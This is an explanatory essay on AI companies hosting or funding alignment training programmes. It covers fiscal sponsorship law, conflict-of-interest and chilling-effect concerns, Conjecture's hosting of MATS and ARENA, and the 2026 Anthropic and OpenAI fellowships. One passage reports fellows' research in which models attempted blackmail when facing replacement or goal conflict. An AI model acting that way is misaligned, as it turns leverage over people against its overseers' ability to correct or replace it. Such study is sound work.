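# When AI companies sponsor alignment training programmes: conflicts of interest and the chilling of criticism

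## What is fiscal sponsorship, and can an AI company provide it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many of its researchers enter through field-building programmes, which are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that bring newcomers into alignment research or AI governance. Such a programme often starts with a few organisers and a willing donor but no legal entity, so it cannot open a bank account, rent a classroom or employ a teacher. The organisers can found a charity, which is slow, or ask an existing organisation to take the money and sign the contracts for them. Sometimes that organisation is a developer, a company that builds AI models (also called an AI lab), and it may then house and pay some people who would otherwise criticise it.

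In fiscal sponsorship, an existing organisation, the sponsor, receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. The term comes from American charity practice. Geering noted in *The Legal Value of Fiscal Sponsorship* (2021) that neither the US tax code nor state corporate law defines it. The practice rests on contracts, tax rulings and habit, so two people who use the term may mean quite different arrangements.

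### From donor to project

In the United States, the donor gives the money to the sponsor rather than directly to the project. The sponsor is a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so the donor can deduct the gift. The lawyer Gene Takagi (2016), in *Fiscal Sponsorship*, explains that the sponsor must treat the gift as restricted funds, which it may spend only on the purpose for which the donor gave them. The sponsor keeps an agreed share as a fee for bookkeeping, payroll, insurance and tax filings. It uses the rest to pay the project's bills or passes it on as a grant.

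The sponsor must also control the money. *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), a ruling by the US tax authority, allows a charity to fund bodies that are not charities if it "retains control and discretion" over the use of the funds and keeps records to prove it. A sponsor that simply forwards donations puts its own tax exemption at risk. Some Americans say "fiscal agent" instead of "fiscal sponsor". Gregory Colvin, whose book on the subject named the models, objects to the term, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, because an agent takes orders and the project gives the sponsor none. This is awkward for a programme that wants to speak freely, because an American sponsor cannot lawfully promise to give up control of the money.

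How far the control reaches depends on the model. Colvin's book describes several, and two are common.

In the comprehensive model, or Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor and has the same legal standing as an internal department. Paid staff are the sponsor's employees and unpaid helpers are its volunteers, according to *The Models*, a summary drawn from Colvin's book. The sponsor owns the project's assets, which for a training programme would normally include the curriculum, recordings and name, and is responsible for its debts. The sponsor's board can also change the project's direction. The organisers keep a contractual right to move the project to another qualified sponsor, but Nonprofit Law Blog's *Do you really know what ‘fiscal sponsorship’ is?* notes that the old sponsor typically has the final say on the new one. Fees are generally 10–15% of donations, according to *Fiscal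 Sponsorships* (2025), a guide from Northeastern University School of Law's legal clinic.

In the pre-approved grant model, or Model C, the project is a separate entity that hires its own staff, files its own taxes and is liable for its own debts. The sponsor vets the project in advance, collects donations on its behalf and grants it the money, for a fee of 4–9%. The project owns its work unless the contract provides otherwise; the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors says ownership can be joint. The sponsor therefore mainly controls money it has not yet paid out. It may redirect that money to another organisation with the same charitable purpose, but a reputation for doing so would soon drive projects away, and Takagi says a sponsor has a business reason to redirect money only in egregious cases.

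### Where a company fits

A US fiscal sponsor is normally a charity, because it mainly offers projects the use of its tax status, though other tax-exempt nonprofits sometimes sponsor projects too. An ordinary company has no such status, and donors can't claim a charitable deduction for gifts to it. An AI company therefore cannot be a fiscal sponsor in the strict American sense, but a charity set up by the company could be.

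An AI company can still take a foundation's money and run a charitable project with it. Runfola and Ali, two accountants, list for-profit entities among the lawful recipients of private foundations' grants, so long as the money serves strictly charitable purposes, which include education and science. The IRS's *Grants to noncharitable organizations* specifies that the recipient must keep the money in a separate fund dedicated to those purposes. The foundation also takes on duties called expenditure responsibility, which the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes. Before it pays, the foundation looks into the company's managers and record. An officer of the company signs a promise that the company will repay any money not spent on the purpose, report every year and open its books. The foundation must report the grant to the IRS, and it owes a tax on the grant if it neglects any of these duties.

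Under the signed promise, the recipient also may not spend the money on attempts to influence legislation. This would limit a programme in AI governance more than sponsorship by a public charity, which may do a fair amount of lobbying. The rule does not restrict criticism of companies.

In the Nonprofit Law Blog's view, most private foundations find the procedure too risky and prefer to give the money to a charity. The charity can then regrant it, and under the pre-approved grant model the sponsored project may be a for-profit company. An AI developer can therefore be the sponsored party in a genuine fiscal sponsorship.

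British law has no equivalent of the American exemption rulings and named models for fiscal sponsorship. The nearest practice is "fiscal hosting", in which a registered organisation holds money for a group that has not registered. *What is fiscal hosting?*, by the Social Change Nest, a large British host, treats "host" and "sponsor" as synonyms and dates the practice's growth in the UK to the mutual-aid groups of the Covid pandemic. One of the host's staff, writing in Philea's *Funders say they want social change* (2026), complains that the model is still in "a grey area" and that many funders do not specify on their application forms whether a hosted group may apply. British tax relief also works differently. Under Gift Aid, a charity reclaims 25 pence for every pound that a UK taxpayer donates, according to the Charity Commission's *Get funding to start a charity*. A company that houses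 a project cannot make that claim.

Charities in England and Wales may still fund companies. The Charity Commission, which regulates them, announced new guidance in June 2026 in *Regulator publishes new guidelines on grant-making*. The guidance itself, *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, allows grants to for-profit companies if the charity restricts the money to its own purposes, puts the terms in writing and monitors the spending. It says this extra care is needed because a company has no duty to follow charity law or to operate for the public benefit. The board of a charity that houses a programme must by law pursue a charitable purpose, while a company in the same role is bound to that purpose only by the grant agreement, and its directors also have a business to run.

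So people use the phrase loosely when they apply it to an AI company. They mean that the company took in the grant, signed the contracts and perhaps paid the staff, which resembles the comprehensive model except that the company is not a charity. MATS, a research-mentoring programme for newcomers to alignment, has had both kinds of arrangement. Before 2024 its fiscal sponsor in the strict sense was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. For its London extension, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $245,000 to Conjecture, an AI company. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) describes this arrangement as a "collaboration" and does not mention fiscal sponsorship.

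### Five roles that people confuse

An organisation can help a programme in any of five roles, each with different powers. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

| Role | What it provides | Power over the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Cash, under a grant agreement | Sets the purpose and conditions; can decline to renew |
| Fiscal sponsor | Legal home, bank account, contracts, oversight of spending | Approves or refuses spending; in the comprehensive model can also dismiss staff or close the programme |
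| Host of the office | Desks, teaching rooms, door passes | Can ask the programme to leave; decides who enters the building |
| Employer of record | Legal employment and payroll for staff whom another organisation directs | Is party to the employment contract and can end it |
| Supplier of mentors and models | Researchers' time, access to AI models, computing credits | Can withdraw them; shapes what participants work on and whom they meet |

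Outsiders often confuse the roles in the top two rows. A funder that dislikes what a programme publishes can usually do little until the grant runs out, whereas a sponsor can act the same day. The support in the bottom row often involves little cash; MATS lists model credits from AI companies separately from its cash donations. But a mentor at a developer may also later recommend a participant for a job, which doesn't appear in any budget.

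Suppose a foundation gives £400,000 for a one-year alignment course and the sponsor charges a 10% fee, or £40,000. The remaining £360,000 pays for four staff (£180,000), thirty participants at £3,000 each (£90,000), rooms and travel (£50,000), and computing (£40,000). If the course spends £30,000 a month, the sponsor still holds £180,000 after six months.

In the comprehensive model, the sponsor holds all of that in its account, and the organisers have no account of their own. The funds are restricted, so the sponsor may not put the £180,000 into its own products. It can, however, refuse to pay a guest lecturer, freeze a vacancy, replace the director, or close the course and spend the balance on another one with the same purpose. The restriction protects only the purpose of the gift, so a sponsor could replace an outspoken director with a quiet one and still be spending all the money on alignment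 training.

If the course were instead a separate body that received its £360,000 in four quarterly grants of £90,000, the sponsor would again hold £180,000 halfway through the year, but the staff would work for the course and keep the curriculum. The weak point is the timing of payments. If the third grant arrives a month late, the organisers must find £30,000 elsewhere, and a young programme seldom has reserves. Some sponsors, as the Northeastern guide mentions, reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance, which leaves the organisers short of cash all year.

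If a company holds the grant, the foundation's terms would probably require it to return any unspent money. The company would then gain no cash by closing the course, but the four staff would still lose their jobs.

### Conflict of interest and chilling effect

Company sponsorship is a worry even if the sponsor in that example never behaves badly or thinks of doing so, because it puts people in a conflict of interest. This is a situation in which someone's duty to one party could be swayed by their own interest or another party's, whether or not it is.

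The standard analysis of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes the primary interest a professional is there to serve from secondary interests such as money, promotion or favours to colleagues. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will weigh more than it should. For example, a course director paid by an AI developer might have to decide whether to invite one of the developer's sharpest critics to lecture. The primary interest is the participants' education, and the secondary interest is the director's salary. The conflict begins when the director signs the contract, and it exists even if the director invites the critic.

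The National Academies' committee argues against waiting to judge the decision itself, because outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, a serious attempt would be intrusive, and anyone competent to judge the result may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are close calls anyway, with respectable reasons on either side, and there might be three good reasons for leaving the critic off the programme. The committee adds that influence can work without the person noticing, and that even small gifts may have an effect. Finding a conflict therefore means judging the situation, without accusing the person in it.

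Charity law in England and Wales leads to a similar conclusion more directly. The Charity Commission's *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest in a charity*, updated in April 2026, divides conflicts into financial conflicts and conflicts of loyalty, and names a trustee's employer as a common source of the latter. A conflict remains even if the charity gets a good deal, so a developer that houses a programme for free creates one just as a developer that takes 10% does.

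A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful and legitimate speech because they fear the consequences, even if nobody has threatened them. The metaphor entered American free-speech law in 1952, in a case about a loyalty oath that Oklahoma required of state employees, including college teachers. American constitutional law deals with chilling effects caused by governments, but the ordinary meaning is wider. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the opening of a recent book on the subject, counts companies among the causes, though it ties the effect to "some threat". In *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, Calvert (2025) says that even the possibility of a bad consequence, such as losing a job, may be enough to make people censor themselves.

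Calvert's wider sense of "chilling effect" is the one that fits a training programme, where open threats would be surprising but hopes of a job are common. A participant might draft a post about a developer's weak safety testing, remember that the developer pays for the course and will be hiring in the spring, and delete it. This would be a chilling effect even if nobody at the company ever knew about the post.

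## What happened when Conjecture housed two training programmes in London?

In 2022 and 2023 Conjecture, a London company, housed two alignment training programmes, MATS and a newer course, ARENA, with money from a foundation. The arrangement became publicly disputed in June 2023, when two anonymous critics published a long post about the company and warned in a footnote of a chilling effect.

### The company and its guests

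Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021 to do alignment research inside a business. In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Conjecture (2022) argued that a for-profit company with products on the market was the best way to reach its goals, because it could scale up investment quickly. Its backers included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later in 2022. Two critics writing as Omega estimated in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) that Conjecture took in roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors. The team had grown from four people to at least 22, about a third of whom worked on products such as a transcription tool. The critics understood that the founders held most of the voting shares and that venture capitalists owned around a third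 of the company.

Conjecture had already tried to train researchers itself. In 2022 Adam Shimi, a staff member, ran Refine, a three-month paid incubator for people who wanted to invent new approaches to alignment rather than join existing ones. Shimi told applicants that they would not have to work on Conjecture's research or collaborate with the company afterwards. That was a sensible promise, but it didn't cover what the fellows might publish about Conjecture.

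In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi reports that all five participants said they would highly recommend the programme, and that together they wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. But none had produced a radically different research agenda, which was the programme's goal, so Shimi scored it 0 out of 5. Shimi planned no second round, partly because MATS was already doing "a great job". Conjecture therefore ended its own programme in November 2022, at about the time it began to house someone else's. Conjecture deserves some credit for publishing this verdict on its own website, although a company may find it easier to admit a failure itself than to hear about it from people it hosts.

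MATS, the mentoring programme, was then part of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. One cohort started in Berkeley and was due to continue in London. In October 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 to Conjecture for this extension. The company would provide office space and operations support, according to *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*. The $245,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2023 was for the London part of the third cohort.

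ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering for people who want to work on AI safety. It was still running courses in early 2026. In May 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $223,569 to Conjecture to host ARENA, and made a separate grant to AI Safety Support for the same programme.

Open Philanthropy's three grants to Conjecture total $925,949, about three quarters of it for MATS. Conjecture supplied the legal home, the office and the operations, and the grant notices record no contribution from its own funds. It may have put in a good deal of staff time, but it was not buying influence with large donations. Open Philanthropy did not say why it chose a company. The most likely reason is that Conjecture already had an office and a payroll in London, which a programme arriving from Berkeley would otherwise have had to find.

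Open Philanthropy's role probably gave the programmes some protection. If it had heard that Conjecture had treated a participant badly, it could have declined to fund another cohort. But a newcomer deciding what to say in public is unlikely to study a grants database, and would mainly know that they were working in Conjecture's office.

### Omega's footnote

Omega posted the critique on 12 June 2023 on LessWrong, a site where many AI safety researchers write, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Conjecture recruited heavily from that movement, so the post reached many people who might work for the company or apply to a programme in its office. It was the second in a series on large AI safety organisations. Omega judged Conjecture's research to be weak, thought the company had hired too fast and saw no clear plan for balancing profit against safety.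 Omega also questioned the trustworthiness of Leahy, the chief executive, partly because confidential sources alleged that the company described itself differently to investors and to safety researchers. The post advised most people to prefer jobs elsewhere.

Sponsorship was a small part of this. In the main text, the authors listed it with tables at career fairs among the "implicit endorsements" that the safety community gave Conjecture, and asked readers to consider how far they wanted to legitimise the company. They put their argument about sponsorship in a footnote. They expected the sponsored programmes to be net-positive and were grateful for Conjecture's help, but worried that people who wanted a place might be reluctant to criticise Conjecture, and that people who attended might become more likely to work there. Newcomers who did not know the company's history might also think too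 well of it. The authors first called this an "overly rosy impression", a phrase that Omega repeated in a comment, and later softened it to a "more positive" one.

On this account, people start holding back criticism when they apply, before Conjecture has done anything for them. That matters because a selective course has many more applicants than participants, and each has a reason to be polite for as long as they keep applying.

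The worry about recruitment is harder to assess. A company that needs engineers benefits from having them trained in its building, even if nobody there mentions a vacancy. But a course meant to bring people into alignment research succeeds when they take alignment jobs, and some of those jobs were at Conjecture. Recruitment does harm only if people choose Conjecture because they know it, when they would have done better work elsewhere. Omega thought most of them would have done better work elsewhere, but a reader with a higher opinion of Conjecture's research would see much less of a problem.

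The footnote proposed four remedies:

- MATS and ARENA could find a more neutral fiscal sponsor in the UK.
- They could hire their staff through an employer of record, such as Deel or Remote.
- If Conjecture continued as sponsor, it could adopt a clear legal separation between itself and the programmes.
- It could also adopt a conflict-of-interest policy to safeguard their independence.

The suggestion of an employer of record implies that Conjecture's support for the programmes included putting people on a British payroll. Omega did not describe what the policy should contain or how the separation would work. Legal separation is also a large request, because a project housed this way has no legal existence of its own. Separating it from the sponsor means founding a new organisation or finding another host.

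Omega, the post's two authors, told one commenter that they had given up any credit for the post and stayed anonymous "to protect against retaliation". They told another that most criticism of safety organisations happens in private conversations that junior people never hear. A third commenter said they had been thinking of writing a critical post about Conjecture but no longer needed to, and that they had spoken to someone else who felt similarly. So at least four people, including the two authors, had serious doubts about the company.

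This is some evidence that people in a small field avoid openly criticising possible employers. It is poor evidence about sponsorship, because Omega had criticised Redwood Research, a nonprofit, under the same pseudonym, and neither author claimed any connection with MATS or ARENA. They seem to have had the ordinary fear of making enemies in a field where they hoped to keep working.

### Conjecture and the commenters reply

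Conjecture had seen a draft, and Omega printed its reply in full. The company called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". It complained that the authors attacked strategies it had since abandoned and obscured the details of private conversations, so it could not respond. It also accused them of drawing mostly on confidential discussions it held in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, and about 15 people who helped distribute the fund's money. Omega denied this and said that more than 90% of the post came from public information and the authors' own impressions. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak. It repeated a standing offer to debate anyone and proposed that every AI organisation answer a questionnaire about its plans.

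Much of Conjecture's reply was about other companies. It pointed out that it had criticised effective altruists for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4. It argued that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it. Conjecture suspected that these disagreements had turned into attacks on its reputation. Omega answered that such views were common among safety researchers and had not influenced the critique.

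Conjecture had a record of criticising the leading AI developers, so a MATS participant who wanted to attack OpenAI probably had little to fear in its office and may even have found encouragement there. In that respect, a small company that opposes the leading developers makes a better host than one of those developers would. But the footnote was about criticism of Conjecture itself, and a company can criticise its rivals freely while disliking criticism of its own conduct. The reply did not mention MATS, ARENA or any of the four remedies, so it is unclear whether Conjecture thought the worry was mistaken or too minor to discuss.

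Readers were divided, partly by forum. One commenter noted that the post had a net score of 113 from 80 votes on the EA Forum but only 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong. Most of the discussion was about research quality and Leahy's character. One reader, who agreed that the post was more of a hit piece than a fair evaluation, did address its advice to reconsider field-building with Conjecture's support. This reader thought the advice might make sense if Conjecture were less competent than OpenAI, but that Omega had come nowhere near showing that it was.

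Another commenter credited Conjecture with having "significantly boosted London as an AI safety hub", which was valuable because Europeans can reach London much more easily than California. This is the best argument for the arrangement, because if London would otherwise have had no course at all, turning the company down would have left no trainees whose independence needed protecting. The grants make that less certain, since the foundation was paying anyway and might have paid a different host, though perhaps not as quickly.

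The commenter who had considered writing a critical post, however, reported hearing at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked at Conjecture or thought of doing so, none of them positive. Conjecture had also lost most of its interpretability team, which studied the inner workings of models, after Leahy moved the team to other work. The commenter "would also be thinking about how to disentangle things like MATS from it" because of concerns about the company's honesty, staff turnover and overconfidence, not about participants' freedom to speak. The comment therefore supports one of Omega's remedies but not the concern that led Omega to propose it.

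A current employee responded that they and all six colleagues they had asked enjoyed working at Conjecture, and a former employee broadly agreed. Neither side had a representative sample, because people seldom complain to a colleague who may post their answer, and people with a grievance tend to seek out a listener who already shares it.

The most useful exchange was about how much evidence a public warning needs. A commenter called Marius, who had no stake in Conjecture, thought that telling alignment researchers not to join a company required an extremely high standard of proof. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that an organisation has strong incentives to recommend itself and will point out any mistakes in a warning, while hardly anyone gains by giving the warning or correcting undeserved praise. If criticism has to meet a higher standard than praise, newcomers will mostly hear praise.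 This persuaded Marius, who in the end objected only to the wording. Rohin was talking about jobs, but the argument is stronger for a sponsored course, because the people best placed to warn a newcomer may depend on the sponsor.

Some readers objected to the anonymity. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a post written in response, called on Omega to disclose the authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest at once. The demand was reasonable, because an author who worked for a competitor of Conjecture would also have had a conflict of interest, and readers could not check for one. But the field was so small that a full list of affiliations might have identified the authors almost as surely as their names.

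One of the anonymous authors, writing as Omega, still found the days after publication "pretty tough" and thought that commenters might have phrased things differently if the authors had used their names. A commenter called Oli, replying on *Omega's Shortform*, disagreed "quite strongly" with the critiques of both Redwood and Conjecture. But Oli wanted more people to scrutinise organisations in the field, especially after the FTX collapse, and offered to help with future posts.

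Nobody identified a participant whom Conjecture had silenced. Omega wrote only that sponsorship "may have a chilling effect" and gave no example, even an anonymous one, although the post relied on unnamed witnesses for other charges. No commenter described a deleted draft, a rejected applicant or a private warning from a manager. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because someone who had dropped a criticism for fear of the company would be unlikely to say so on a forum where its employees were commenting. The prediction in Omega's footnote was plausible, but nobody tested it, for instance by surveying the London participants.

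### Stability AI and EleutherAI

Leahy's previous project had also depended on a company. EleutherAI, which he co-founded in 2020, was an online research community that built large language models and released them publicly, partly so that outsiders could do safety research on them. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided much of its computing power. According to Omega, Stability AI also directly employed key EleutherAI staff "in a relationship we believe was similar to fiscal sponsorship".

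Omega thought EleutherAI produced little alignment work while Leahy was there, and guessed that a wish to please its sponsors had contributed. One supporter, the computing company CoreWeave, had provided computing power and then used EleutherAI's models to sell a commercial service. The guess may be right, but a simpler explanation is that EleutherAI had set out to build and release large models, and would probably have spent most of its effort on that whoever was paying. Omega acknowledged that EleutherAI's models turned out to be useful to safety researchers elsewhere.

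The example raises a risk that the footnote on MATS and ARENA leaves out. A sponsor can affect what a group works on even if nobody holds back criticism. If a company offers plenty of computing power for building models but nothing for studying their dangers, the group will tend to build models, and its members may sincerely believe this was their own choice.

By June 2023 EleutherAI had begun to employ its staff through its own nonprofit. Its researchers were no longer employees of Stability AI, but that company's founder, Emad Mostaque, sat on the nonprofit's board with Leahy and so still had a say in how EleutherAI was run.

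## How do AI companies support alignment training in 2026?

By 2024, MATS had taken a similar step to EleutherAI's, leaving its American fiscal sponsor and becoming a charity in its own right. It now also has a British company, whose only member, according to MATS, is the American charity. The company lets MATS sign contracts in London without a host such as Conjecture.

AI companies have meanwhile started their own programmes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a fellowship since 2025, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began one in September 2026. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a wider trend of large developers paying for outside research through fellowships, residencies and university partnerships. A company that runs its own fellowship doesn't hold a grant from a foundation, so it isn't a fiscal sponsor even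 in the loose sense. It has more control than Conjecture had, because it both sets the programme's purpose and pays for it. Developers also support independent programmes, mainly by providing mentors and access to models.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its fellowship as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on safety research with its staff, starting in March 2025. More than 200 people have taken part since then. The fellowship now lasts four months, full time, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for a cohort that starts in January.

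Constellation, a nonprofit that runs a research centre in Berkeley, California, manages the applications and interviews as Anthropic's recruiting partner. Anthropic's researchers also help to choose the fellows. In the 2025 round, a team lead from the company's alignment group discussed research ideas with each finalist for 15 minutes. Once the fellows arrive, Anthropic mentors pitch projects to them, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor, within the company's research priorities.

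In 2026 Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 a week in Britain. It also pays for about $15,000 of computing per fellow per month (Anthropic, 2026). Over four months, this comes to roughly $67,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing for a fellow in the United States, excluding the mentors' time, the offices and Constellation's work.

Anthropic said at the launch that it would not officially employ the fellows. In its American posting of August 2025, it said that a "third-party talent partner" would employ them and that some benefits would come through an employer of record. It did not name the partner, and it named no employer in its 2026 postings. A fellow can therefore work on Anthropic's questions for four months, with its funding and an Anthropic mentor, without being its employee.

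Besides recruiting, Constellation runs the Berkeley workspace and supports the fellows who work on safety and security. Its job advert for a *Research Program Manager* lists duties that include coaching, performance management and helping the people they manage find full-time jobs. A fellow who falls out with a mentor may therefore have someone to talk to who doesn't work for Anthropic. But Constellation also supports OpenAI's fellowship, and either company could take its programme elsewhere, so Constellation's managers have a reason to stay on good terms with both.

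The programme is no longer only about alignment. By July 2026 Anthropic had five streams of fellows, including ones for reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems. Anthropic supports the fellows whose projects aim to make models more capable, while Constellation supports only the safety and security fellows. Everyone still applied through the same portal, though Anthropic was working to separate the applications. A newcomer who joins through an alignment programme may therefore find that the company is also training people for the rest of its business.

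Many fellows go on to work at Anthropic. In the July posting, the company reported that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. It had put the figure at over 40% in January 2026, and the later range probably reflects differences between cohorts. According to the programme page, over 35% of past fellows took full-time jobs at Anthropic working on AI safety, or about 70 people if nearly all of the 200 have finished.

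These figures don't show that the fellowship made anyone want to work at Anthropic. The company lists interest in working there full-time among the things that make an applicant a good fit, so many fellows would probably have applied for a job there anyway. Anthropic also says it has supported many others who went on to safety work elsewhere.

Anthropic openly uses its fellowship to recruit, which Omega worried about at Conjecture. In its 2025 posting, Anthropic told applicants that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". That year it also advertised for a programme lead to build "one of the premier pipelines" for safety research and talent. The four-month fellowship is in effect a job trial, and Anthropic hires about one fellow in three.

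The fellows get a lot in return. Over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, compared with over 80% in one earlier cohort, though the lower figure may only mean that recent fellows are still writing. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, so the programme is open to people whom a university laboratory would probably turn away.

Some of the published work is unflattering to Anthropic. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models, including Anthropic's own, into simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers behaved harmfully, including by attempting blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Anthropic presents the project as an example of the programme's work.

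Fellows can evidently publish bad news about Anthropic's models. But the research areas that the company lists for its safety fellows are technical, and none would cover an argument that Anthropic released a model too early or weakened a safety commitment. A fellow could still make that argument in their own time, but would then be criticising a possible employer in public.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

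OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship in April as a pilot for "external researchers, engineers, and practitioners". The first cohort started on 14 September 2026 and finishes on 5 February 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They can work remotely or alongside other fellows in Constellation's building in Berkeley.

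OpenAI promised a monthly stipend but did not give the amount in its announcement. Scholars World, a Nigerian scholarship site that reposted details from the application form, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to about $15,000 a month for computing. If that is right, OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer exactly, and a fellow who completes the programme will receive about $80,000. The site also lists 16 potential mentors, all from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, and a final selection stage in which applicants have a live interview with possible mentors. Constellation is again involved from the start, and applicants send their questions to an address there.

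Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems. They therefore have less to keep secret, and OpenAI has less reason to ask for a broad confidentiality agreement. But a fellow who wants to criticise the company can't check what it says about its unreleased models or internal safety work, and has to rely on what any paying customer could find out.

The launch attracted suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker published a long investigation of the company. The magazine reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams and stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. OpenAI may have timed the announcement with the article in mind, but it could hardly have arranged mentors, a workspace and an application form in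 a few hours. The Next Web's more serious point was that the fellowship directs outsiders to safety questions "at arm's length" and doesn't rebuild the dissolved teams.

That phrase describes the ban on internal access better than it describes the rest of the programme. OpenAI employees interview the applicants and supervise the work, and OpenAI pays the stipend. OpenAI has not said who, if anyone, employs the fellows. The programme has no record yet of the jobs fellows take afterwards, because the first cohort is still at work.

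### Google and other developers

Google and its DeepMind unit run broader schemes, which place student researchers and fellows on their research teams for several months to work on a wide range of AI topics, according to THE Journal. A student on such a team is closer to an intern than to a participant in a field-building programme. For newcomers to alignment, Google DeepMind's main contribution may be the time of its safety staff, some of whom mentor through MATS in London. Victoria Krakovna, for example, mentors in MATS's *Google DeepMind* stream and works on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

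Constellation also runs the Astra Fellowship, which pays fellows $8,400 a month and gives those who do experiments about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic's stipend of $3,850 a week comes to nearly $16,700 a month, about twice what Astra pays. MATS pays $1,600 a week but also provides free housing and meals. Nonprofits can match the companies on computing but apparently not on pay, so a newcomer with rent and student debt has a good reason to choose a company's programme even if they would prefer to be independent of the company.

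### What the programmes publish about their terms

Anthropic's programme page and 2026 postings don't cover confidentiality, the company's right to review papers before publication, or ownership of results, which are the rules a newcomer would check to see how freely they could write. They do give public output as the goal, and fellows mostly use tools from outside the company, such as open models and public interfaces, which suggests that there is little to keep secret. But some work may still use internal tools, and the goal of publishing papers doesn't give fellows the right to publish a particular one.

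OpenAI's announcement does not address any of the three points either. The closest terms it has published are for a different scheme, which gives researchers up to $1,000 of credits. OpenAI requires those researchers to follow its usage policies and asks them to read its sharing and publication policy before they apply. It has not said whether that policy also applies to the safety fellows. THE Journal's account of Google's schemes does not cover the subject either.

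The contracts may cover all of this, perhaps generously, but applicants see them only when an offer arrives. In its 2025 round, Anthropic gave successful applicants one week to accept, though they could ask for longer. A week is enough time to read a contract but leaves little time to get advice on it, and few people would risk losing their place by negotiating a clause about publication.

A fellow usually writes the paper with a mentor, who is an employee and presumably needs the employer's approval to publish. The employer may therefore review the paper even if the fellow's own contract gives it no right to do so.

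### MATS and its donors

MATS is the best case for examining whether a programme can depend on AI developers without taking their money, because it is an independent charity that publishes its donations. It received $20,891,404 in cash in 2025.

| Donor, 2025 | Cash | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $15,453,260 | 74.0% |
| Good Ventures | $4,558,450 | 21.8% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $450,000 | 2.2% |
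| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $289,000 | 1.4% |
| Four smaller donors | $140,694 | 0.7% |

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures, the foundation that has long been its main funder, together gave MATS $20,011,710, or about 96% of the cash. MATS thus depends heavily on one group of donors. That group has its own ties to AI companies, but no AI company appears on the list.

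MATS lists the AI companies' support among its non-cash gifts. Anthropic gave credits worth $35,000 in late 2024. In November 2025, Google gave credits for its Gemini models, which MATS values at $100,000, or about 0.5% of that year's cash funding. Thinking Machines, another developer, gave research grants the same month, but MATS does not state their value. In March 2026, OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex, worth an estimated $120,000.

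These are small sums for a programme of this size. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, so OpenAI's gift comes to $1,000 per fellow if shared equally. For the winter 2027 programme, MATS offers each fellow $24,000 for computing over 12 weeks. If every developer withdrew its credits, MATS could buy the same access with a small part of its budget.

MATS could not easily replace the mentors who work for AI developers. It pairs each fellow with one or more experienced researchers, and many of the best-known ones are developers' employees. MATS's *Anthropic* page describes a "coalition" of 11 mentors, all Anthropic employees. Neel Nanda, who has led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 MATS participants. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 100 mentors in total but doesn't break them down by employer. The 11 Anthropic mentors would make up about a tenth of a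 cohort that size, not counting those from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The donations page doesn't include a value for the mentors' time. If each of the 11 spends five hours a week on MATS for 12 weeks, and an hour is worth $300, their time is worth $198,000. That is twice the value of Google's credits but only about 1% of the cash. No plausible hourly rate would make the companies look like large supporters of MATS, because money is a poor measure of what a mentor provides.

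MATS mentors have influence before the programme starts, because they interview applicants and rank the ones they want. MATS then matches these rankings with the applicants' own. In the summer programme, fellows who joined the large stream of Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI mentors began with a "Project Pitch Session", which Anthropic runs. Dozens of researchers described projects they would like to see done, and the fellows had about a week to try some out. The researcher who had pitched a project became its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones.

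At the end of the programme, fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, with MATS paying for their living costs and computing. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants need a strong project and an endorsement from their mentors. About 80% of applicants succeed, but for a fellow in the Anthropic stream, the next half-year's income still depends partly on the good opinion of an Anthropic employee, even though a charity pays it.

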